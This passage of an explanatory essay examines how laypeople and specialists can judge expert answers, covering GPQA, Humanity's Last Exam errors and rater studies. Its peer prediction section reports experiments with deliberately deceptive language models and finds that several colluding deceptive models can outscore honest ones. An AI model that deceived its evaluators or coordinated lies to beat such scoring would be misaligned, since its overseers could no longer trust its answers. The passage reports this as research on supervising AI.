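Some disputes in mathematics also end with a result that outsiders can check. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers could never add up to another fifth power. Nearly two centuries later, two mathematicians found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which proves Euler wrong. But outsiders have no such test for a long proof of a theorem that nobody uses, and the theorem's links to cryptography are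 too remote to show that the proof is correct. Some claims in literary scholarship may also become checkable, such as who wrote an anonymous novel, if a signed contract turns up. Both fields therefore have claims on each side of Nguyen's line, though mathematics has many more on the testable side.

Nguyen also reports a stronger claim by the philosopher Elijah Millgram, that every academic discipline is at least subtle. Millgram's evidence is that university deans can't judge job candidates outside their own fields and have to rely on the department. Even members of the department often count a candidate's peer-reviewed publications instead of judging the work, which leaves the decision to specialists in the candidate's subfield. If Millgram is right, an expert from another field is not much better placed than the homeowner to judge a specialist's work.

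### Whether a client can buy expertise

The researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that clients who could not do a piece of intellectual work themselves usually fail to get good work from the experts they hire. He was criticising plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which studies how to make such systems pursue what people intend. He begins with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince them that this is impossible.

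Clients who don't know a field may ask for the wrong thing or misunderstand what they get. They may also choose the wrong expert, because it takes some skill to tell skilled people from confident ones. Above all, they may not notice that the work is bad, and so have no reason to correct it. johnswentworth recommends that clients learn as much of the field as they can, and thinks even partial knowledge helps.

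In the comments, Jonathan Paulson objected that this argument proves far too much, because no single person could design an iPhone or a modern airliner, yet companies make both by dividing the work among specialists. johnswentworth answered that he was describing what happens by default, and that outsourcing can succeed. He thought it mostly succeeds when the client could have done each piece of the work, or when the product is fairly standard and other experts can spot bad work. In medicine, for example, placebos easily fool patients, but doctors have some idea of what should work. The patient is then relying on agreement among experts and on credentials, which have the weaknesses Goldman described.

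A commenter called DirectedEvolution argued that non-experts can buy any achievable result that they can recognise, provided they can describe it and make a credible offer. John F. Kennedy could have promised $500 million to whoever landed American astronauts on the Moon, without knowing how to build a rocket. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because there was then no standard method for testing whether a treatment worked. johnswentworth largely accepted this argument, which is in effect that clients can buy expertise in the fields that Nguyen calls obvious.

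Simon Fischer made a similar point about software, which a client can test by clicking around in it. But recognising a bad result is enough only for a client who can keep trying. johnswentworth replied to Fischer with the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for an app to keep track of customers. His uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but this did not help him find a competent developer, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app until somebody did it well.

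In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy defended the principle that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. She argued that if this were mostly false, someone who solved a hard problem would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. She thought a cautious client could get some value from an AI expert, but agreed that a deceptive AI would still be dangerous. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people who can't recognise a good solution will also fail when they do the work themselves. johnswentworth's evidence is mainly a comic sketch and anecdotes, which illustrate how hiring an expert can go wrong but don't establish how often it does.

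### Scoring experts by one another's answers

Peer prediction is a family of methods from game theory that compares experts' answers only with one another, so the judge doesn't have to understand them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. In slides for a talk on the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many full turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3.

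The correct answer is 4, though the obvious one is 3, the ratio of the radii. The centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4, a distance of 8π, and the small circle makes one turn for every 2π its centre travels. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college admissions test, and the person who set it got it wrong.

Suppose a judge who knows no geometry asks Alice and Bob a geometry question, and asks each to guess the other's answer. Alice answers 4 and guesses that Bob will say 3, because she can see the tempting mistake. Bob answers 3 and expects Alice to say the same. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so the simplest form of peer prediction ranks her higher. The idea is that better-informed people can work out what less-informed people will say, but not the other way round. A majority vote would favour 3 if most people made Bob's mistake.

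This version is easy to cheat. Alice could answer 17, still guess that Bob will say 3, and win just as clearly. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask participants only for their answers and give the predicting to a third party, whom the slides call Carol. Carol estimates how likely Bob's answer is, first without seeing Alice's answer and then with it. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

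If Alice's answer raises Carol's estimate from 25% to 50%, Alice scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 12.5%, she scores about −0.69. Each participant's score combines the results from every pairing and every predictor in Carol's role.

The logarithm gives Alice a reason to be honest, assuming that she and Carol share the same beliefs about how people's answers are related and that Bob answers honestly. If Alice privately concludes that the answer is 4, her expectations about Bob are exactly those that Carol would form on hearing "4". If Alice gave an answer that led Carol to different expectations, Alice would expect Carol's forecast to be less accurate and her own score to be lower. Carol also has a reason to be honest, because she is scored on the accuracy of her forecasts. Qiu and colleagues state the general result as an equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to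 gain by being the only one to lie. The theorem is about each participant's incentives and does not guarantee that a correct answer will score higher than somebody else's wrong one.

Real experts don't share all their background beliefs. A second theorem, which doesn't assume that they do, shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if there are enough participants and predictors, all drawn from the same population, and their beliefs differ by a limited amount. The number required grows with the size of those differences and the precision wanted. For a four-option question, with the two measures of variation adding up to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 720 participants and as many predictors. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the experiments, which often used four participants and one predictor, were far outside the range the theorem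 covers.

Peer prediction nevertheless gave some encouraging results in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who used 37,079 questions from 85 domains. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to favour answers with high peer prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than having a model with 7 billion parameters judge the answers directly. Small models did worse than random guessing when they directly judged deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction could still separate honest from deceptive models when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. All the participants and predictors were language models, so the results don't show how well the method would work with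 human experts.

The correlation between average scores and actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The contrast between mathematics and the humanities resembles Nguyen's line, but that line doesn't seem to explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, which consists largely of facts that anyone can look up. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method resists deception better in science and mathematics because background beliefs differ less there.

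Dishonest participants can outscore honest ones when there are enough of them. In one test with four participants and a predictor of 7 billion parameters, the honest participants scored higher when only one was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. Participants who tell similar lies can predict one another well. With a much smaller predictor of 360 million parameters, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover only participants who lie alone, not groups that collude.

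According to the slides, Alice also has no incentive to reveal something that nobody else knows, because it won't help Carol to predict Bob. A specialist who is the only person to have noticed an error could be in this position. Qiu and colleagues propose a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows, but they call this a heuristic, not a robust solution.

The judge also has to choose a predictor. On individual answers, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues say such correlations tend to be low when an answer can only be right or wrong, but this doesn't explain why one of them is negative. They recommend testing several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. A layperson who does this relies on the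 predictor's track record, and someone who already knows the field has to supply the correct answers.

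## Graduate science questions answered with a search engine

Lay people who don't want to rely on a specialist's credentials or track record can try to check the specialist's claim directly, and would probably start with a web search. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), released by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is the clearest measurement of how well people outside a field can answer its questions with web access. These participants could search the whole web and took plenty of time, so most of their failures probably came from a lack of training in the field.

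### How specialists wrote and tested the questions

Specialists who held or were pursuing PhDs wrote multiple-choice questions in their own fields, with one correct option and three wrong ones per question. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer each question and commented on it. The writer then revised the question once, and a third specialist tried the new version.

Three experts from other fields, not members of the general public, also attempted each question. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary in From the New World, describes them as PhD candidates in other domains. For example, a chemist might get a question on quantum computing.

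Rein and colleagues offered these outsiders large bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to keep working. Many rating jobs instead pay by the task, which rewards people for stopping early. The outsiders spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, whereas a rough budget allowed about 20 minutes for an outsider and 15 for a specialist checking a colleague's question. Specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average, and the project cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary.

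The main set has 448 questions, but developers mostly test their models on the Diamond subset of 198. Rein and colleagues included a question in this subset if most of the outsiders got it wrong and at least one of the two specialists got it right. If the other specialist got it wrong, the mistake had to be clear and demonstrable.

### Scores with and without guessing

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders chose the correct option on GPQA 34% of the time. Random guessing among four options gives 25%. Specialists scored 65% on all the questions Rein and colleagues collected, including those later discarded.

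We can correct for guessing by assuming that someone knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Their accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. For the specialists, *k* is about 53%, and for the outsiders it is about 12%. By this estimate, a highly educated outsider with half an hour on the web could answer roughly one question in eight without guessing.

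The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is too simple. Someone who could always rule out two options and guessed at random between the other two would score 50%, and the formula would credit them with knowing a third of the answers. Tempting wrong options can make the formula underestimate what people know. Someone who knew 20% of the answers, but chose tempting wrong options so often that they got only 17.5% of the rest right, would also score 34%.

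The specialists' 65% partly reflects the quality of the questions. A specialist could disagree with the answer key because they had made a mistake, the key was wrong, or the question had no single answer. Rein and colleagues read all the specialists' responses and found that the specialist acknowledged or described their own mistake in a quarter of the disagreements. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The other 26% remain unexplained, so up to about a quarter of the questions collected may have been faulty.

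### Why searching doesn't settle a question

One physics question was about the depolarising channel, a standard model of noise in a quantum computer. It listed the channel's Kraus operators, the matrices that define it, and asked which formula described the output state.

One kind of noise turns a quantum bit's state, ρ, into a weighted mixture of ρ and three altered versions of it, *X*ρ*X*, *Y*ρ*Y* and *Z*ρ*Z*, one for each basic kind of error. In one convention, ρ has a weight of 1 − 3*p*/4 and each altered version has a weight of *p*/4. In another, the weights are 1 − *p* and *p*/3. Both describe the same noise, but they define *p* differently. A chemist who finds the first formula on a lecture page could easily reject an option that uses the second.

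The first specialist to try the question got it wrong, later called the mistake careless, and remarked that solvers tend to start calculating when they could simply eliminate options that violate conditions every such channel must meet. One condition, completeness, means here that the weights must add up to 1. One weight of 1 − *p* and three of *p*/3 add up to 1, but one of 1 − *p* and three of *p*/4 add up to only 1 − *p*/4. The formula must also be linear in ρ, which rules out any option containing ρ². The arithmetic is easy, but an outsider has to know that the conditions exist, and searching for the words in the question may not turn them up.

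The question also contained errors. The second specialist pointed out that it referred to the Kraus operators of a state, although only channels have them. The wording stayed because the single round of revision was already over. One of the coefficients was also wrong. A physicist who contacted the team after the release could still identify the correct option from linearity and completeness. An outsider who searched for the question's exact wording would have had no warning that part of it was wrong.

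### What the outsiders did not have to do

The question writers set out to defeat search engines, so the 34% does not describe scientific questions in general. A physicist with a browser can presumably find the boiling point of a common solvent. The Diamond subset is selected even more strictly. At least two of three outsiders must fail each question, so their accuracy cannot exceed 33%, however capable they are. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of test results for AI models, attributes the 65% and the 34% to Diamond, although 34% is above that limit.

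The outsiders also chose among four options, which is easier than judging a single answer. But a rater usually has an explanation to read, and GPQA's outsiders had none. An explanation of the quantum question might mention that the weights must add up to 1, and a chemist could look up that condition and check the sum. An equally fluent explanation might apply the wrong convention and lead the chemist to choose the wrong option with more confidence. GPQA can't show which would happen more often.

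The scores allow a rough guess about preference data. Suppose that raters see one correct and one incorrect answer, recognise the correct one whenever they know it, and otherwise choose at random. With the corrected figures, outsiders would prefer the correct answer 56% of the time and specialists 77%. Nobody tested this on GPQA, and instead of choosing at random, real raters respond to length, tone and apparent thoroughness, which could raise or lower the outsiders' figure.

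### Models that outscore the specialists

When GPQA came out, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 39% on Diamond, well below the specialists. GPQA therefore suited sandwiching experiments, which need specialists who know more than the model. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% for that model, and Artificial Analysis got 96.3% in an independent run. The highest score in LLM Reference's public listing, *GPQA*, is 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from an October 2026 run that the listing credits to the research organisation Epoch AI. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* shows that the evaluator no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated.

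For comparison, LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists the specialists' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. It is a secondary source, but the figure is consistent with the selection rules, which allowed questions that one specialist got wrong. Specialists no longer outscore the best models on this set. The questions have been public since 2023, so some of the models' success may come from having those questions in their training data. Even so, when a specialist and a leading model disagree on a Diamond question, the model's answer is now more likely to match the answer key.

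A model that scores 96% gives a different answer from the key on about eight of the 198 questions, and some of those differences may be due to errors in the key. Two specialists can both agree with a wrong key. Suppose that 26% of the questions originally collected were faulty, and that specialists matched a faulty key only by luck, a quarter of the time. Then about 3% of the questions on which both specialists agreed with the key would be faulty. If a misconception common in the field led specialists to match a faulty key half the time, the share would be about 15%.

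Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid, according to LabIndex. If so, a model that scores 96% must be matching the key on some questions that have no valid answer. It could do this by memorizing the key or by predicting the writers' mistakes, and neither would indicate greater scientific knowledge.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for faulty answer keys with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, using language models as the test-takers. A question looks suspect if weaker models answer it almost at random while stronger ones converge on an option that the key marks wrong. The method flagged 6 of 165 GPQA questions (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of all questions in the audit.

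That pattern could come from a wrong key, or from strong models falling for a wrong option that a specialist wrote to tempt outsiders. The auditors, who were in much the same position as GPQA's outsiders, did not try to decide which explanation applied to each question. They treated every GPQA key as correct in their main analysis, on the grounds that non-experts can't reliably judge the subject matter.

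### Errors in keys that specialists wrote

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test that would stay difficult for longer. They offered a prize pool for questions and accepted only those that leading models had failed. Graduate-level reviewers assessed the questions in two rounds, and the published test has 2,500.

This last rule tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly will seem to fail. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones pass the filter, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

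FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its audit, quoted at length in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 points). The audit covered 321 questions without images, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. An AI agent and independent specialists checked the answers and found support for about half, while another fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse had an interest in the result, because a faulty answer key would excuse some of its agents' wrong answers, but it published examples that others can check.

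One question asked how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed container of medicine, remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour and cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the standard as applying that limit only to vials and requiring staff to use ampules immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found slides on the California pharmacy board's website that could easily give a reader the one-hour figure, so a careful outsider with a search engine might have confirmed the wrong answer.

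Another question was what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The answer in the key was nectar. FutureHouse found records of related insects feeding on nectar but none for snakeflies. This is weaker evidence, because a record could exist that FutureHouse didn't find, and FutureHouse conceded that somebody might once have seen a snakefly feed on nectar.

FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, which it thought had encouraged trick questions. It also pointed to the review process, in which reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a writer's explanation if this would take more than five minutes. GPQA's specialists had to work out an answer themselves, so a wrong key had a good chance of showing up as a disagreement. Reading an explanation for five minutes is closer to a rater's job, and specialist training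 does little to help a reviewer catch an error that would take an hour to find.

Phan and colleagues responded by commissioning another review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They reported in a revised version of their paper that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, which they said was in line with other difficult tests and with how often physicians disagree on complex topics. The figure would be 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. That is just below FutureHouse's interval of 25.3% to 32.7%. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how many specialists must object before an answer counts as wrong. The two reviews also covered somewhat different questions.

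In the later project *HLE-Verified* (2026), two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to flawed questions, and other experts settled on a final version. The project corrected and re-verified 1,143 questions, nearly half of the exam. A repair could change the question's wording or the worked solution without changing the answer, so the number of wrong answers may be lower. The teams attempted repairs only in mathematics and scientific fields where experts could reliably establish and reproduce a correct answer, and classed flawed questions from other fields as uncertain.

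## Long answers compared by crowdworkers and by specialists

Most of what raters read has no answer key, unlike GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, whose keys contain some wrong answers. Chatbots usually answer in paragraphs, which can contain an error, leave out something important and still be pleasant to read. A rater choosing between two such answers notices some of these qualities and decides how much each matters. If a lay rater and a specialist choose different answers, their choices alone don't show why, and one way to find out is to ask for their reasons.

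### The reasons raters gave

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 specialists in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, history and computing through Upwork, a freelancing platform. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and some experience of working in it, for example as a teacher. GPQA's requirements for experts were stricter. The specialists made 260 judgements on 140 pairs of answers. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained every choice in a paragraph.

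The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. In 75 of the pairs, one answer was a popular one by a forum member and the other was by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. Forum members wrote both answers in the other 65. Averaged across the fields, the specialists preferred GPT-3's answer 62% of the time. The figure was 90% in economics and law but only 24% in history, where the human answers were longest. GPT-3 is long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from these percentages, and the reasons for the preferences are more useful.

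Xu and colleagues compared the specialists' explanations with ones that crowdworkers had written about answers from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that searched the web and cited what it found. They analysed 50 explanations from each group. Specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of theirs and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the specialists' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers were much more likely to choose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor, and was equally common in both groups.

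One crowdworker compared two explanations of why the planets orbit in nearly the same plane, and praised the longer one as "very useful, interesting, and detailed". It included the claim that Pluto's orbit is tilted because Pluto is isolated and has low gravity. Astronomers usually attribute the tilt to Neptune's outward drift early in the solar system's history, which carried Pluto with it. A rater who knows no astronomy has little reason to doubt the explanation's claim about Pluto, and may well count it in the explanation's favour.

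Some of the contrast between the groups probably comes from how they gave their reasons. The specialists' form had direct questions about factual errors, missing points and irrelevant material, so naturally they mentioned these. Their explanations averaged 174 words, compared with 46 for the crowdworkers, which left room for more points. The two groups also judged answers to different questions. The crowdworkers had WebGPT's sources, and some used them well. One noticed that an answer called pi bonds the weakest type of chemical bond, when its sources said only that they were weaker than sigma bonds.

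Raters' choices don't always match their stated reasons. Xu and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer would match the specialists' choices 68% of the time. For WebGPT's crowdworkers, the same rule would match 57% of choices between two model answers and 52% of choices between a model answer and a human one. Longer answers are often more complete, so the specialists may have had good reasons for preferring them. But someone who simply likes longer answers could give the same reason afterwards.

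### What a specialist noticed about blood clots

One question was whether the body absorbs all blood clots, how it does so, and whether their location matters. A forum member answered "Kind of" and said that blood dissolves clots over time. The member mentioned having a clotting disorder and taking blood thinners to speed this up, and added that blood flow and nearby muscles make a difference. GPT-3's answer was no. According to that answer, the body's natural clotting mechanism usually breaks clots down, but some persist and cause problems, and clots in veins usually take longer to break down than clots in arteries.

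The specialist preferred GPT-3's answer because the forum member had said that blood thinners break down clots, which they can't do. Blood thinners such as heparin and warfarin make new clots less likely and help to stop existing ones from growing. The body dissolves clots with an enzyme that cuts through fibrin, the protein mesh that holds them together. Doctors use drugs called thrombolytics to speed this up in emergencies such as some strokes.

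A lay rater could easily miss this error. The answer does well on an indirect check because the name "blood thinner" makes the claim sound plausible and the writer takes the drug. A direct check would be easy, since a search for "do blood thinners dissolve clots" should bring up the correct explanation within a minute. But the rater would first have to pick out that claim from the half-dozen in the paragraph, whereas GPQA's non-experts knew which question to research.

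GPT-3's answer also contains a mistake. The clotting mechanism forms clots, and a separate process breaks them down. The specialist doesn't mention the mistake in the part of the explanation that Xu and colleagues print. Perhaps the specialist missed it, or thought it was just careless wording that wouldn't mislead anyone. A mistake about what a drug does seems more serious, since a patient might act on it.

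Another specialist compared two answers about why men go bald on top but not at the sides. The specialist chose GPT-3's answer because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the forum member's gave a single theory. The environmental cause it gave was that hair at the sides gets less sun. But surgeons treat baldness by moving hair follicles from the back of the head to the top, where they generally keep growing, which would be odd if sun exposure were the cause. The specialist wrote that 95% of cases are hereditary, yet counted the extra cause in the answer's favour, which shows that valuing completeness can lead a specialist to reward a false addition.

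### How often specialists disagree

When two of these specialists judged the same pair, they chose the same answer about 80% of the time. WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time on the pairs they judged. Chance alone would give about 50% in both cases. The specialists' Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history.

Two physics specialists disagreed about which explanation of how a loudspeaker can play many frequencies at once was better. One explanation compared the sound to two ocean waves that meet and form a new pattern. The first specialist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse (the water moves across the direction of travel) while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves along it). The second preferred it because the image was easy to picture. The difference between the waves is real, but the first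 specialist arguably gave it too much weight, since waves of both kinds add together in the same way.

In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians agreed more on whether an answer was correct or relevant than on whether it told the patient about risks. Six physicians assessed 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by two language models. Three physicians rated each answer on these three qualities, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence. For whole answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 on correctness, 0.71 on relevance and 0.24 on risks.

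When physicians rated the answers sentence by sentence, their agreement rose to about 0.9 on correctness but fell to about 0.3 on relevance. A physician can judge whether a sentence is true mostly from the sentence alone, but needs the whole answer to see whether it helps. Risks are harder to judge because the physician has to think of a missing warning and decide whether the patient needed it. The high agreement on correctness doesn't prove that the physicians were good at finding errors. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that can be high simply because nearly every sentence is correct and everyone approves it.

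### What each group asks of an answer

Lay raters and specialists may also want different things from an answer. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for judging model answers. The lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant worked on three requests in one field, such as a request for advice on breakfast cereals or for a hint for a student stuck on an equation. They wrote criteria after reading each request, then revised or added to them after seeing answers from three models.

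For the cereals, one dietitian wanted the model to recommend only products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for both fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For a woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, a dietitian gave a formula for how much she should drink, while a lay user wanted a basic explanation of the disease. On weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, and a lay user asked for examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods.

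In nutrition, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria each about diet safety before seeing any answers, and 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none at either stage. When a model recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling (alternating high- and low-carbohydrate days), a dietitian added a rule against both. In mathematics, only the teachers wrote criteria about the correct use of concepts and mathematical language.

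In nutrition, lay users wrote an average of 1.8 criteria each about layout before seeing any answers, while the dietitians wrote none until they had seen them. The dietitians then wrote 4.2 criteria each about making the answer understandable, compared with 1.8 for the lay users. One dietitian wanted the model to avoid the term "glycemic index", which describes how quickly a food raises blood sugar. The dietitians evidently cared about clarity too, but needed to see an unclear answer before they wrote criteria about it. Teachers and pupils wrote about the same number of criteria asking for reasons and justification.

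With five people in each group, one person can heavily affect these averages. Szymanski and colleagues also compared criteria rather than judgements, so a lay user who wrote nothing about safety might still have objected to a dangerous diet. Even so, the lay users' omissions are informative, because anyone can apply many of the dietitians' rules. The hard part was knowing that sugar needed a limit and what the limit should be. In the United States, the daily value for added sugar is 50 grams, so a rater who knows the 20% rule only has to check the label for 10 grams or more.

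### Specialists near the question and specialists in it

Specialists also differ in how close their work is to the question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using long reports by AI systems that search the scientific literature and cite what they find. They tested how well a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, matches human specialists. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report on how much of the expected content it covered, whether its paragraphs were relevant, and how well its citations supported its claims.

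The human judges were four people with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and the fifth in mathematics. They first ranked reports on randomly assigned computer science questions, three reports at a time, and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each question. In the near-expert condition, the four computer scientists then chose questions in or close to their own areas. In the deep-expert condition, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research, and ranked the resulting reports.

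For each pair of reports, Hwang and colleagues checked whether the model judge and the specialist preferred the same report or both called a tie. The judge agreed with near-experts on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts on 57.3%. The team concluded that the judge resembles a general researcher more than someone who has worked on the exact topic.

This is plausible but not well established. The percentages correspond to 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance. The deep experts also judged answers to different questions, included the mathematician, and compared a slightly different set of AI systems. On the relevance of paragraphs, the result was reversed, with the judge agreeing with near-experts on 43.3% of pairs and with deep experts on 54.7%.

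A follow-up gives some support to the distinction. The specialists reviewed cases where they had disagreed with the model judge about relevance, this time seeing the judge's reasons. Both groups insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion. The near-experts may have found the reasons convincing, or they may have trusted the model more than their own knowledge of the topic.

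When two specialists ranked the same reports, they agreed on only 55.0% of pairs. Much of the disagreement came from pairs where one specialist gave a tie and the other a preference. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement if such pairs earn half credit, but half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so the second count must have been more lenient than they describe. The specialists' ratings also show that they cared about different things. One specialist's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citations. The model judge's agreement with randomly assigned specialists was 51.6%, nearly as high as the specialists' agreement with one another, but that agreement is a low standard.

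### Claims with a known answer

Disagreement among specialists doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they had to check. The specialists were PhD-level researchers in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in areas where they had published peer-reviewed work as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident checking.

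For each claim, the specialist had to decide whether the scientific literature supported it, contradicted it or was inconclusive. Specialists could consult the literature and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which made up about a quarter of the claims.

Huang and colleagues made most of the test claims by putting an error into a genuine sentence from a report. For example, if a report says that an exercise programme reduced falls among patients in two hospitals, the altered version might say that it reduces falls among older people in general, credit the finding to the wrong paper, or reverse cause and effect. Verifying such a claim is much easier than checking an unfamiliar one, because the person who makes the change only has to confirm that it introduced an error. For the correct test claims, they chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a specific statistic.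 A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each one. After the main task, they showed the specialists which claims were tests, and the specialists confirmed that these were sound.

The specialists got 87 of the 143 test claims right (60.8%). These claims were in the part of the data that Huang and colleagues used for their main results, and 120 of them contained an inserted error. If either kind of rejection counted, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. On the same assumption, the specialists accepted at least 33 claims that contained an inserted error, because only 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been about correct claims.

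The 60.8% accuracy comes from a set of test claims that was 84% false, whereas about 27% of the other claims turned out to be unsupported. Someone who accepts most claims unless something looks wrong will do badly on the test claims and better on a typical report, so the figure doesn't measure specialists' usual accuracy. But the result shows how easily researchers can miss an error in their own field, even when they expect a test and have chosen the report themselves. No lay raters took part, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done.

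### When professionals prefer the model's answer

Specialists often prefer model answers to their colleagues' answers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions that first-year students might ask after class, and the research team chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions that somebody else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could also draw on the textbook.

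The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written either answer, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the model's answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time. All sixteen favoured the models overall, though one preferred them only 56% of the time. They also flagged 3.5% of model answers and 12.1% of professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning. The rate varied among professors from 1% to almost 40%.

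These results partly reflect how the professors had to write. They aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and were told not to look anything up, so a better-prepared professor might have done well against the models. Salinas and colleagues told the models to match the professors' typical length, around 90 words. Longer answers still tended to win, but length, structure, readability and other measurable style features explained only part of the models' advantage. The answers' content probably explains some of the rest.

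When two professors compared the same Gemini answer with the same answer by a colleague, they agreed about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases and 77% on policy questions. Two people who each independently chose Gemini 76% of the time would agree about 63% of the time. The 65% is therefore weak evidence that professors share a standard beyond their general preference for the model. The 77% is stronger evidence, although policy questions seem least likely to have a single right answer.

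To compare more models, Salinas and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as a judge. It matched the professors' majority choices about as well as the best-matching professor did, and it ranked every AI system above the average professor. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can favour long answers or answers that resemble their own. Even a judge without these biases would at best reproduce the professors' preferences, including those based on overlooked errors.

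In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians also ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above other physicians' answers, whatever the rater's region or experience. Patients rated a model's answers higher than physicians' in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, which concerned surgery for obesity. On five-point scales, the model scored higher for completeness (4.5 to 3.4) and empathy (4.1 to 3.2), but only slightly higher for clarity (4.8 to 4.6). Patients considered the model's answers slightly too long and the physicians' answers too short.

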